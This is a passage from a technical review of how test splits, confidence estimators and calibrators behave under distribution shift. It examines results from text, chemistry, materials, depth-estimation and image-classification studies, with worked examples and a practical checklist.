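| Headline writing | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Translation quality (an error, so lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on the new samples for all seven tasks, length splits for five and Wasserstein splits for four. The mean squared error against the new samples was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length splits and 0.011 for Wasserstein splits. Much of the error comes from one task, detecting swapped words, for which all the splits gave poor estimates. Without that task, the error is about 0.015 for random splits and 0.004 for Wasserstein splits, so Wasserstein splits are still more accurate than random ones.

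However, a split that is better on average can still predict performance poorly on a particular task. The emoji predictor did worse than guessing on the Wasserstein splits but better than guessing on new tweets.

Random splits could also favour the model that does worse on new data. Removing the tagger's last layer, which takes neighbouring tags into account, lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930.

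Søgaard and colleagues conclude that their results invalidate the covariate shift assumption, which they take to mean that a developer can estimate performance on new data by reweighting the old data. They reason that if even the worst-case split is too optimistic, no reweighting can be enough.

This claim is stronger than the experiments support. The Wasserstein splits weren't the worst case, because each used a group of neighbouring examples around a randomly chosen centre, and the score was averaged over five splits. A harsher weighting of the same data might have matched the new samples. Each split also involved training a new model on different data, whereas reweighting estimates how one fixed model will perform.

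Even if no reweighting of the dataset can reproduce the fall in accuracy, the relation between input and label could be unchanged. Suppose the wildlife classifier gets at least 65% right in every part of a daylight dataset and 50% right on infrared photographs. No weighting of the daylight photographs can give 50%. This could be a covariate shift that goes outside the support of the data, or the relation may have changed too. Søgaard and colleagues allow that differences between annotators could explain the tagging result. A fall in accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes. Duan and colleagues could show that large discounts had changed in meaning only because they had outcomes for the new customers and trained a second model on those outcomes.

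The results are evidence against the hope that a hard enough split gives an upper bound on later error. Søgaard and colleagues recommend collecting several independent test sets, and using several biased splits only when that isn't possible. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of 257 papers, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) conclude that the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

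### Evidence from chemistry and materials science

Drug researchers use models to pick promising molecules from libraries that are much more varied than the models' training data. Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2024) argue in *Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance* that the usual scaffold split is too easy a test for this. Benzene and pyridine, the two most common scaffolds in one of their datasets, differ by a single atom, but a scaffold split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Guo and colleagues compared scaffold splits with two kinds of clustering on 60 datasets, each recording how tens of thousands of molecules affect one cancer cell line. The harder kind first uses UMAP to compress each molecule's description to a few numbers.

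In a follow-up, *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025) measured how similar each test molecule was to its nearest neighbour in training, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.717 for random splits, 0.625 for scaffold splits, 0.417 for an older clustering method called Butina, and 0.375 for UMAP splits. On one cell line, they counted how many of each model's 100 top-ranked molecules were active. A random forest had more than a pretrained graph network on the random split (97 to 94) but fewer on the UMAP split (43 to 67).

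The harder split isn't necessarily more realistic. Guo and colleagues defend its realism by pointing out that molecules in real screening libraries cover a much wider range than the training data, but they did not compare the splits' scores with results from a later screening. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites Sheridan's finding that splits with very dissimilar test molecules gave overly pessimistic estimates, and that time splits gave the estimates closest to later performance. Most public chemistry datasets have no dates, so they can't be split by time.

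Some of these splits may not make the parts differ. *Chemical space separation* (Reimer, Do and Green, 2026) compared splits of eight smaller datasets by the average similarity over all pairs of a training and a test molecule. On three of the datasets, neither scaffold nor UMAP splits differed significantly from random splits. Scaffold splits were most like random ones when each scaffold had few molecules, since a scaffold split with one molecule per scaffold is a random split. *KinDEL* (2024) rejected scaffold splits for this reason after finding about 300,000 scaffolds in its data, many with only one compound.

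An average over all pairs can miss the similarities that matter most, though. If one of 1,000 training molecules is nearly identical to a test molecule, it adds at most 0.001 to the test molecule's average similarity, but it may make the prediction trivial. The nearest-neighbour measure would detect it.

Reimer and colleagues also report that the splits made no significant difference to accuracy in most combinations of model and dataset, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They made five splits of each kind and corrected for 34 comparisons. If a model has one score per split, the smallest possible p-value from comparing five scores with five is about 0.008, or 0.27 after multiplying by 34, so no drop could have been significant, however large. One classifier's AUROC on a toxicity dataset fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and the difference was not significant.

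Judging a split's difficulty by model performance is circular. If a developer calls a split hard because models do badly on it, a model that does well makes the split look easy, so no model can ever show that it generalises. The developer should therefore measure the difference between the parts of the split separately from the drop in model performance.

The same kind of split can also raise error much more for some properties than for others. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), scaffold splits raised the error of the same kind of model by 83% for the energy of dissolving in water, 38% for solubility and 4% for lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water).

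*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests, each of which held out a whole group of materials, such as all those that contain magnesium. The models predicted formation energy and were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean. In 85% of the tests that held out one element, a graph network scored above 0.95, even though its training data included no materials containing that element.

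To explain this, they compressed the network's vectors for the materials to two dimensions and estimated how densely the training data surrounded each test material. In one database, training data covered 76% of the materials with magnesium, so most of that test was interpolation. It covered only 13% of the materials with oxygen, and the network's R² was above 0.9 on those covered oxygen materials and close to 0 on the rest. Another group had used materials with five or more elements to show that large models can generalise, but training data covered 92% of those.

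The distinction affects whether more training data helps. In a test on hydrogen compounds, which were mostly outside the covered region, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the error five times larger. Li and colleagues acknowledge that density is an imperfect guide to error on individual materials. Still, a developer could use the same check to divide a held-out set into covered and uncovered examples and report the quality of the confidence scores for each group.

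### Checking confidence as well as accuracy

Fewer studies have examined confidence scores in this way, and their results are mixed. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) tested conformal prediction under scaffold splits. For lipophilicity, intervals with a 90% target covered 90.5% of test molecules on a random split. On a scaffold split, coverage was 84.1% when calibration molecules shared scaffolds with the training set and 90.4% when they had new scaffolds. Both scaffold-split results used the same model and test molecules, so the choice of calibration data caused the shortfall.

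On a second dataset, which records whether molecules cross from the blood into the brain, the confidence scores looked better on the scaffold split than on the random split. ECE fell from 0.075 to 0.046 and the Brier score from 0.091 to 0.065. But 82% of the scaffold split's test molecules cross into the brain, compared with 76% in the random split, and a more one-sided test set is often easier. A developer who looked only at ECE might conclude that the scores improve on unfamiliar molecules.

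*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares random splits with real later data for three models that predict whether a user will click on an item. Their ECE was 0.0051, 0.0038 and 0.0051 on the random split, and 0.0092, 0.0069 and 0.0070 on data from the days after training. When the models were trained on a later period, each model's AUROC on the random split was within 0.001 of its value on the following days, but the ECE was 52%, 96% and 117% of its value on those days. The random split therefore made one model's calibration look about twice as good as it was, despite the close match in AUROC. Only this model, the simplest of the three, showed the effect reliably across random seeds.

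Neither paper tests whether a constructed split predicts the quality of confidence scores on new data. If the examples have dates, a developer can test this by holding out the most recent ones, constructing several splits from the rest, and checking which split gives the ECE and AUROC closest to those on the held-out examples.

### A checklist

- Remove duplicates and near-duplicates before splitting. Reimer and colleagues found 124 repeated entries in the blood–brain dataset, 74 of them with conflicting labels. A model gives identical molecules the same prediction and the same confidence, so when their labels conflict, it has to be wrong about one of them.
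- Compare the label proportions of the two sides, and report confidence for each class. *Calibration and generalizability of probabilistic models on low-data chemical datasets with DIONYSUS* (2022) adds the labels to the vectors before clustering, so that no cluster has an extreme mix of labels.
- Keep the sizes equal when comparing splits. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) compares a hard split with an ordinary scaffold split that uses the same groups of molecules and the same 70/10/20 proportions. Test-set size matters as well as training-set size. Some of Guo and colleagues' UMAP test sets were much smaller than the random ones, and picking the top 100 of 1,801 molecules is less selective than picking the top 100 of 4,731, which by itself tends to lower the share of active molecules among them.
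- Measure the difference between the parts in more than one way, including the similarity of each test example to its nearest training example.
- Make several splits of each kind and report the range. In *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026), conformal sets covered between 38% and 80% of the rarer class over ten scaffold splits of one dataset. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) uses 200 scaffold splits, over which the mean AUROC was 0.959, compared with 0.972 for random splitting.
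- Vary the settings of the splitter too. When Larson and Shah changed the number of clusters in their minority-label split from 5 to 200, the drop in accuracy changed by a median of 15.9 points.

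## Training a confidence estimator on constructed splits

A constructed split can supply training data as well as test data. An estimator that must do well on one part of a dataset after learning from another gains less from patterns that hold in only one of them. Qu and colleagues apply this idea at every training step. They draw two deliberately different batches, a virtual training set and a virtual testing set, and update the estimator so that learning from the first also improves its scores on the second. The task model and the estimator's structure stay the same, so a developer can add the method to an existing estimator such as ConfidNet or SLURP.

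### Too few errors

The method also addresses the imbalance of correctness labels. On the training images of KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car, 99.8% of the depth model's correctness labels are ones and 0.2% are zeros.

Suppose an estimator learns from 1,000 predictions, of which 998 are correct. A common training loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln s for a correct prediction with score s and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. An estimator that gives every prediction 0.998 has an average loss of 0.014, although its scores don't distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones. One that gives 0.9 to every correct prediction and 0.1 to every wrong one ranks them perfectly, but its loss is about seven times as high, at 0.105. Training can therefore lower the loss a lot just by raising all the scores.

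The usual remedies for an imbalance between right and wrong predictions are to give errors more weight in the loss or to repeat them in the training data. Both prepare the estimator for only one fixed mix. Qu and colleagues treat imbalance and unfamiliar inputs as the same problem, because in both cases the estimator has to work on a distribution it wasn't trained on. They vary the mix of correctness labels on odd-numbered training steps and the inputs on even-numbered ones.

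### Drawing the batches

1. At the start of each epoch, they split the training data at random into two halves, one for varying the correctness labels and one for varying the inputs.
2. They divide the first half at random again, 60% for virtual training and 40% for virtual testing, and check which of the task model's predictions in the 40% are correct.
3. They cluster the second half by its feature statistics, into six clusters by default, and pick one cluster at random for virtual training.
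4. On odd steps, they draw a random training batch from the 60%. They then pick a percentage between 0 and 100 at random, and draw a testing batch from the 40% with roughly that percentage of correct predictions.
5. On even steps, they draw the training batch from the chosen cluster and the testing batch from one of the other five, picked at random.

For depth, where every pixel has its own error, they count a whole image as correct if its average relative error is below 25%.

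The wildlife classifier gets 50 of its 10,000 training photographs wrong, so the 40% part contains about 10 errors. In step 4, a testing batch of 64 photographs with 25% correct predictions needs 48 errors, so each of the 10 has to appear about five times. The random division changes every epoch, so all 50 errors eventually get used, but the estimator could still memorise them.

Step 4 also affects calibration. The testing batches on odd steps contain 50% errors on average, and the other batches contain about 0.5%, so errors make up about 13% of the estimator's training examples. If an estimator trained on correctness labels couldn't tell the photographs apart, it would give them all a score of about 0.87, even though the classifier's accuracy on them is 99.5%. Qu and colleagues report only ranking measures, which don't measure calibration. A developer who wants to read the scores as probabilities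 would need to recalibrate them after training.

### The virtual update and the real one

Let $\phi$ be the estimator's parameters, and let $L_{tr}$ and $L_{te}$ be its losses on the virtual training and testing batches. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast a loss rises as each parameter increases. Each step has three parts. The virtual update takes an ordinary training step with learning rate $\alpha$:

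$$\phi' = \phi - \alpha\nabla L_{tr}(\phi)$$

The virtual test computes $L_{te}(\phi')$, the loss of the updated estimator on the testing batch. The real update then goes back to the original parameters and changes them, with learning rate $\beta$, to lower both losses:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \beta\nabla_\phi\Bigl[L_{tr}(\phi) + L_{te}\bigl(\phi - \alpha\nabla L_{tr}(\phi)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Suppose an estimator has one parameter $\phi$, currently 0, with training loss $L_{tr} = (\phi-1)^2$ and testing loss $L_{te} = (\phi-3)^2$. The slope of $L_{tr}$ is −2, so the virtual update with $\alpha$ = 0.1 gives $\phi'$ = 0.2, where the slope of $L_{te}$ is −5.6. But the real update changes $\phi$, and since $\phi' = 0.8\phi + 0.2$, $\phi'$ moves only 0.8 for every 1 that $\phi$ moves. The slope of the testing loss with respect to $\phi$ is therefore −5.6 × 0.8 = −4.48. Adding the −2 from the training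 loss gives −6.48, so the real update with $\beta$ = 0.1 moves $\phi$ from 0 to 0.648.

The factor of 0.8 comes from the second derivative of the training loss. Calculating its equivalent for a large network takes a lot of compute because it requires differentiating through the virtual update. *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization* (2026), which deals with detecting faked speech, describes a first-order version that takes less compute because it treats the virtual step as a constant. In the example, this drops the factor of 0.8 and gives a slope of −7.6. Joint training, which adds the two losses at the original parameters, gives −8.

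### Gradients that agree

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced the objective in *Learning to Generalize* to train classifiers on several known domains. At each step, they randomly assign some domains to virtual training and the rest to virtual testing. Qu and colleagues replace the known domains with batches from a single dataset and use the same expansion to explain why the method should work.

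For a small step, a function changes by roughly its gradient times the step: $f(x) \approx f(b) + \nabla f(b)\cdot(x-b)$. Setting $f = L_{te}$, $b = \phi$ and $x = \phi - \alpha\nabla L_{tr}(\phi)$ gives

$$L_{te}(\phi') \approx L_{te}(\phi) - \alpha\,\nabla L_{tr}(\phi)\cdot\nabla L_{te}(\phi)$$

so the whole objective is approximately

$$L_{tr} + L_{te} - \alpha\,\nabla L_{tr}\cdot\nabla L_{te}$$

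In the one-parameter example, the approximation gives 9 − 0.1 × (−2) × (−6) = 7.8 for the virtual testing loss, close to the exact 7.84.

The first two terms are the joint training loss. The third lowers the objective when the two gradients point in similar directions. Suppose the estimator has two parameters, the weight it puts on blur and the weight it puts on a bright background. The gradient is (1, 2) on a batch of daylight photographs and (1, −2) on a batch of night ones. Lowering the blur weight reduces the loss on both batches, but lowering the brightness weight reduces it on the daylight batch and raises it on the night batch. The dot product is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so the third term adds 3α to the objective. A virtual step on the daylight photographs raises the loss on the night ones by the same amount.

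Joint training adds the two gradients, which gives (2, 0). The gradients (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have the same sum but conflict much less. The third term of the objective distinguishes the two cases, because the second pair has a dot product of 0.75 and so lowers the objective by 0.75α. Over many steps, this should move the estimator towards parameters where learning from one batch also helps on the other.

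The dot product also grows when the gradients get longer. Doubling both gradients in the second pair raises it from 0.75 to 3, although the angle between them stays the same. Li and colleagues therefore also propose a version that divides the dot product by both lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle. The cosine is −0.6 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, whatever the gradients' lengths.

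To first order, the two batches are interchangeable, since swapping them leaves all three terms unchanged. The estimator learns from both, so the virtual testing set is training data, and good results on it are no evidence of how well the estimator will do on new inputs.

It is also unclear how much the third term contributes. Qu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.0005 for depth and 0.00001 for CIFAR-10. To get the factor of 0.8 from the example at these rates, the second derivative of the loss would have to be 400 for depth and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, instead of 2. The loss of a large network can curve that sharply in some directions, but in the others the method is almost the same as joint training.

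### Results on depth and classification

For depth estimation, Qu and colleagues started from SLURP, trained it on KITTI and tested it on KITTI and Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. They then fine-tuned it on Cityscapes and tested it on ordinary Cityscapes images and versions with fog or rain. AUSE-RMSE in the table is AUSE computed from squared errors, and lower is better.

| Training data | Test data | AUSE-RMSE, SLURP | AUSE-RMSE, with the method | AUROC, SLURP | AUROC, with the method |
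|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 1.68 | 1.65 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| KITTI | Cityscapes | 9.48 | 8.26 | 0.400 | 0.601 |
| KITTI, then Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 3.05 | 0.60 | 0.849 | 0.933 |
| KITTI, then Cityscapes | Heaviest fog | 3.41 | 0.93 | 0.801 | 0.938 |
| KITTI, then Cityscapes | Heaviest rain | 3.08 | 1.08 | 0.857 | 0.909 |

The second row is the only test on a separately collected dataset. SLURP's AUROC of 0.400 is worse than random, and reversing its ranking would have raised it to 0.600, almost the same as the method's 0.601. A developer couldn't have known to reverse the ranking without labelled Cityscapes images, so the gain is real, but 0.601 is still weak. Splitting KITTI differently can't supply distances for the half of the image that has none. Yu and colleagues note that this gap, and the sparse measurements in the other half, limit models trained on KITTI when they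 are tested on Cityscapes.

Yu and colleagues report the same baseline figures for fog and rain as Qu and colleagues, but the other way round, so one of the papers has probably swapped the headings. Heavier weather didn't make ranking harder. In the tests labelled as fog in the table, SLURP's AUROC rose from 0.788 at the lightest level to 0.801 at the heaviest.

On image classification, the gains were mostly tiny. Adding the method to ConfidNet raised AUROC from 98.82% to 98.91% on MNIST and from 92.12% to 92.26% on CIFAR-10. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate fell from 3.33% to 2.22% on MNIST and from 44.94% to 44.69% on CIFAR-10. These percentages would fit a classifier that made 90 errors on MNIST and 781 on CIFAR-10, in which case the method caught one more error on the first and two more on the second. Qu and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between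 training runs, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The results were different on ImageNet, where Qu and colleagues added the method to Steep Slope Loss, a training loss that pushes the features of right and wrong predictions apart. AUROC rose from 73.68% to 78.60%, but AUPR-Error, which depends heavily on the lowest-scoring predictions, rose only from 10.26% to 10.33%. A user who checks only the few most doubtful images would probably notice little improvement.

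### Where the gain comes from

Qu and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and repeated the tests after fine-tuning on Cityscapes. The table shows AUROC.

| Training | Cityscapes | Heaviest fog | Heaviest rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLURP | 0.849 | 0.801 | 0.857 |
| Errors repeated until balanced | 0.865 | 0.823 | 0.866 |
| Virtual update, random batches | 0.852 | 0.803 | 0.859 |
| Joint training, differing batches | 0.867 | 0.829 | 0.869 |
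| Virtual update, only correctness labels varied | 0.908 | 0.864 | 0.889 |
| Virtual update, only inputs varied | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.890 |
| Full method | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.909 |

Neither the virtual update nor the differing batches did much alone. With random batches, AUSE-RMSE on Cityscapes was 2.88, compared with 3.05 for SLURP and 0.60 for the full method. This fits the gradient argument, because two random batches from the same data usually have similar gradients, and joint training doesn't penalise gradient disagreement. The improvement from joint training to the full method is still surprisingly large, given how small $\alpha$ is.

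Varying the inputs helped only slightly more than varying the correctness labels. In the transfer from KITTI to Cityscapes, AUROC rose from 0.400 to 0.524 with clusters alone and to 0.509 with varying shares of correct predictions alone. A large part of the improvement on unfamiliar inputs therefore didn't depend on clustering. The two variants also overlap, because one cluster may contain more errors than another, and a batch full of errors may contain more dark or distant scenes.

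The method also beat simpler ways of handling the imbalance. Weighting errors by their rarity lowered AUSE-RMSE on Cityscapes from 3.05 to 2.56. Weighting errors 20 times as heavily as correct predictions, the best of four other weights, lowered it to 2.59. Varying the correctness labels with the virtual update lowered it to 1.33.

The method's gains were small on KITTI, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it removed 80% of the sparsification error on ordinary Cityscapes images. Small gains would be expected when the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, because a shortcut that works on one usually works on the other, so unlearning it helps little. But after fine-tuning, ordinary Cityscapes images are in-distribution too. SLURP also had room to improve on KITTI, since its AUROC of 0.895 is below the 0.933 that the method reached on Cityscapes. Neither the imbalance nor the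 unfamiliar inputs explain why the gains on KITTI and Cityscapes differ so much, so this result in particular needs an independent replication.

Qu and colleagues compared settings on the same test sets they report results for, and they don't mention a separate validation set. The 60/40 division in step 2 beat 50/50 and 70/30 on all three measures and all three test sets, as one would expect if they chose it using those sets. Choosing settings this way probably made the results look a little better than they should, but it can't account for most of the gain. On Cityscapes, AUSE-RMSE was 0.71 with the worst of the three divisions and 1.03 with the worst number of clusters, two, both far below SLURP's 3.05.

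There is little independent confirmation of the method. The public code covers only MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the gains were smallest. The journal version, *Towards More Reliable Confidence Estimation* (2023), adds experiments on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with a class, but these extend the method to another task rather than test it independently. It also changes the real update to search for flat minima, where small changes in the parameters barely affect the loss. Work on faked speech was still using the objective of Li and colleagues in 2026, but with known source domains and for a different task.

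### Filtering images and projecting gradients

A more recent method also compares two gradients, but it creates the shift by altering images and trains the classifier itself instead of a separate estimator. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, start from the observation that many shifts mainly change the fine detail of an image, such as noise and texture. A classifier that relies on this detail can be confidently wrong when it changes. Their method, FGR, removes some of it during training:

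1. For the first 200 of 350 epochs on CIFAR, they train the classifier normally.
2. In each later epoch, they pick 5% of the training images at random. They cut each image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, convert each block into a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and round away most of the fine ones. JPEG compression works the same way.
3. At each step, they compute the gradient $g_{main}$ of the classification loss on a batch from the mixed set of filtered and unfiltered images.
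4. They compute the gradient $g_{cal}$ of a calibration loss on a batch of unfiltered images. The loss is a version of ECE that shares each prediction among neighbouring bins, so that it changes smoothly and has a usable gradient.
5. If the dot product of the gradients is zero or more, they update the classifier with $g_{main}$. If it is negative, they first remove the part of $g_{main}$ that conflicts with calibration:

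$$g = g_{main} - \frac{g_{main}\cdot g_{cal}}{\lVert g_{cal}\rVert^2}\,g_{cal}$$

With the gradients from before, $g_{main}$ = (1, 2) and $g_{cal}$ = (1, −2), the dot product is −3 and the squared length of $g_{cal}$ is 5. The corrected gradient is (1, 2) + 0.6 × (1, −2) = (1.6, 0.8). Its dot product with $g_{cal}$ is 0, so a small step along it leaves the calibration loss unchanged to first order. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is the smallest correction to $g_{main}$ that avoids raising the calibration loss.

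The third term in Qu and colleagues' objective gradually moves the parameters towards places where the gradients agree. The projection instead corrects each conflict when it occurs and needs no second derivatives. It also treats the two losses differently, with calibration on unfiltered images as a constraint that everything else must satisfy. The guarantee that the calibration loss won't rise covers only one small step on one batch of training images. Most of the experiments used momentum, which mixes in earlier gradients, so even a single step could raise that loss.

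FGR uses dual focal loss, a classification loss that already reduces overconfidence, so comparing FGR with that loss alone shows what the filter and projection add. The table gives ECE in percent. The datasets ending in "-C" contain test images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption. Office-Home tests a classifier on a visual style, such as clip art, that was absent from its training data.

| Test data | Cross-entropy | Dual focal loss | FGR |
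|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23.51 | 16.19 | 9.02 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 41.21 | 9.99 | 8.53 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 25.83 | 13.12 | 12.39 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospitals) | 12.23 | 2.74 | 2.36 |
| Office-Home (new style) | 36.45 | 22.91 | 20.41 |

FGR improves greatly on ordinary cross-entropy training on every dataset, but outside CIFAR-10-C, most of the improvement comes from dual focal loss. FGR also wasn't always the best method. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, did better on Tiny-ImageNet-C, with an ECE of 11.75%. With a small vision transformer on Camelyon17, dual focal loss alone had an ECE of 9.15%, compared with 10.14% for FGR.

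Zhang and colleagues also tested the parts of FGR separately. In one variant, they replaced the projection with a weighted sum of the classification and calibration losses.

| ECE in percent | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 11.54 | 9.78 | 2.24 | 2.57 |
| Projection only | 2.24 | 18.60 | 2.57 | 6.05 |
| Weighted sum | 1.72 | 7.93 | 1.66 | 11.17 |
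| FGR | 0.65 | 6.78 | 1.14 | 2.62 |

On CIFAR-10, the filter provided most of the robustness to corruption but made the classifier badly underconfident on ordinary images, which the projection corrected. On iWildCam, filtering alone did as well under the shift as filtering with the projection. The weighted sum was competitive on three of the datasets but failed on iWildCam, which supports the claim that a fixed weight is hard to choose.

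FGR's ECE varies a lot between experiments. On Camelyon17, it is 2.36% in the main comparison and 1.14% in the ablation. On CIFAR-10-C, it is 6.78% in the ablation and 12.20% in the batch-size comparison at the default size of 128. These differences are larger than many of the gaps between methods, so small leads in these tables are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

FGR adds little training time, raising it from 1.62 to 1.92 hours on CIFAR-100. A developer who already has a trained classifier can freeze everything except the last layer and apply FGR to that. This took 0.29 hours and gave similar results, with an ECE of 7.07% on CIFAR-10-C.

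There is no direct comparison between the two methods. Zhang and colleagues measure calibration and don't use Qu and colleagues' method as a baseline, while Qu and colleagues measure ranking. FGR suits a developer who can retrain the classifier and wants usable probabilities, while Qu and colleagues' method suits one who can't change the classifier and mainly wants to find its errors.

### Whether the virtual testing set has to resemble deployment

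Qu and colleagues argue that the virtual testing set only has to differ from the virtual training set in such a way that the estimator can't do well on both by using knowledge specific to one distribution. They say it doesn't have to imitate the conditions in which people will use the estimator. If they are right, this would help a developer with one dataset, who usually doesn't know how those conditions will differ from the data.

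Their results support part of this. Training on batches that differed worked far better than training on random ones, and training on differing parts of KITTI helped on Cityscapes, although the method used nothing from Cityscapes. But the gradient argument only covers patterns that change between the two batches. Suppose the estimator has a third parameter, the weight it puts on colour, and the gradients are (1, 2, 3) by day and (1, −2, 3) at dusk. The dot product is 1 − 4 + 9 = 6, so the objective now favours this combination, mainly because the colour gradient is the same in both batches. If the reserve then buys infrared cameras, the images will have no colour, and training will have done nothing to reduce the estimator's reliance on it. Li and colleagues point out that earlier methods for domain generalization assume that what the known domains have in common will also hold in new ones.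 Qu and colleagues' method has to assume the same about what its clusters have in common.

A difference of the wrong kind may do harm. Zhang and colleagues tested AugMix, which trains on heavily altered copies of each image. Compared with ordinary training, AugMix lowered ECE on CIFAR-10-C from 23.51% to 11.03%, but on iWildCam it raised ECE from 14.99% to 22.18% and lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 49.1%. AugMix doesn't use a virtual update, so this result tests the claim only indirectly, but it shows that training on varied images doesn't protect against every shift.

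FGR's results are also inconclusive. Its filter is close to JPEG compression, which is one of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and several of the others blur the image, which also removes fine detail. The large gain on CIFAR-10-C could come from the filtered training images resembling the test images. But the filter and projection added much less on CIFAR-100-C, which has the same corruptions.

Qu and colleagues always clustered by the same feature statistics, so they didn't compare one kind of input difference with another. A direct test would train the same estimator several times, with batches that differ in lighting, background or species, and compare the results on photographs from a new camera. Until someone runs that test, a developer who expects a change in lighting should cluster by lighting, and should keep at least one cluster out of training because the virtual testing sets can't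 serve as a final test.

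## Recalibrating confidence scores for shifted inputs

A developer who can't retrain the classifier or the estimator can still correct the scores with a post-hoc calibrator. An estimator trained with Qu and colleagues' method may need one too, because training on error-heavy batches can push its scores too low. Developers normally fit the calibrator on a random held-out part of the dataset, so it tends to be overconfident when the inputs shift.

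### Why the corrected scores become too high

A calibrator replaces a raw score with the accuracy of the held-out predictions that had that score. This accuracy is an average over different kinds of photograph, so when the harder kinds become more common, accuracy falls but the calibrator's output stays the same. This is why the constant score of 0.8 became too high when the reserve moved its cameras from the meadow to the wood.

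Raw confidence scores usually fall as images get harder, but accuracy falls faster. Tomani and colleagues sheared CIFAR-10 images by increasing angles until their classifier's accuracy was close to chance. Its probabilities spread out over more classes, yet expected calibration error (ECE) rose for every calibrator they had fitted on ordinary images. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), ECE was 1.54% on the two digit datasets used for calibration and 16.2% on a third, MNIST.

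Recalibrating on familiar data can make confidence scores on shifted inputs less accurate than leaving them alone. In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021), Gong, Lin and colleagues trained classifiers on one visual style of Office-Home and tested them on another. The average ECE was 8.66% without calibration and 10.45% with a temperature fitted on the training style. This could happen if a classifier is slightly underconfident on familiar images. The fitted temperature is then below 1, which raises all the scores, including those on unfamiliar images that are already too high.

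### Fitting the calibrator on noisy images

The remedy of Tomani and colleagues is to make the held-out images harder before fitting the calibrator:

1. They measure the classifier's accuracy on the held-out images and choose ten evenly spaced targets between chance and that accuracy. For a ten-class classifier with 91% accuracy, the targets are 10%, 19%, 28% and so on up to 91%.
2. For each target, they add random Gaussian noise to every pixel and adjust its variance until the classifier's accuracy matches the target.
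3. They pool the ten noisy copies of the held-out set, keep the true labels, and fit an ordinary calibrator on the result.

The pooled set contains many errors, since average accuracy in the example is about 50%. But the evenly spaced targets are also an assumption about how severe future shifts will be. If most shifts are mild, the calibrator will make the scores too low.

They tested the CIFAR-10 classifiers on images they had rotated, sheared, moved or zoomed, and the ImageNet classifiers on images with artificial corruptions such as blur, fog and noise. The table gives the mean ECE over all types and strengths of change for six of their eleven classifiers.

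| Classifier | No calibration | Temperature, ordinary images | Temperature, noisy images | Isotonic, ordinary images | Isotonic, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
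| ImageNet, Xception | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.101 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetv2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.181 | 0.046 |

Fitting on noisy images improved isotonic regression on all eleven classifiers and temperature scaling on nine. The clearest failure was temperature scaling for VGG19 on ImageNet, where noisy images raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.045 to 0.093. That classifier's ECE was only 0.057 without any calibration, so there was little overconfidence to remove, and the noisy images probably led to a temperature that was too high.

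The CIFAR-10 result is encouraging because rotated images look very different from noisy ones. However, the rotations and other changes also got stronger until accuracy was near chance or the changes reached their maximum strength, so the tests covered a similar range of difficulty to the noisy images. The method also lowered ECE for every calibrator on ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs of familiar objects from unusual angles and against new backgrounds, but that test used only one classifier.

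Fitting the calibrators on more realistic image changes worked less well than fitting them on plain noise. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, images with speckles, blur, spatter and stronger colours gave an ECE of 0.102 with temperature scaling and 0.127 with isotonic regression, compared with 0.053 and 0.049 with plain noise. The researchers take this as evidence that noise is a good substitute for shifts in general, but the difference may instead be because they tuned only the noise to cover every level of accuracy.

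### The cost on familiar images

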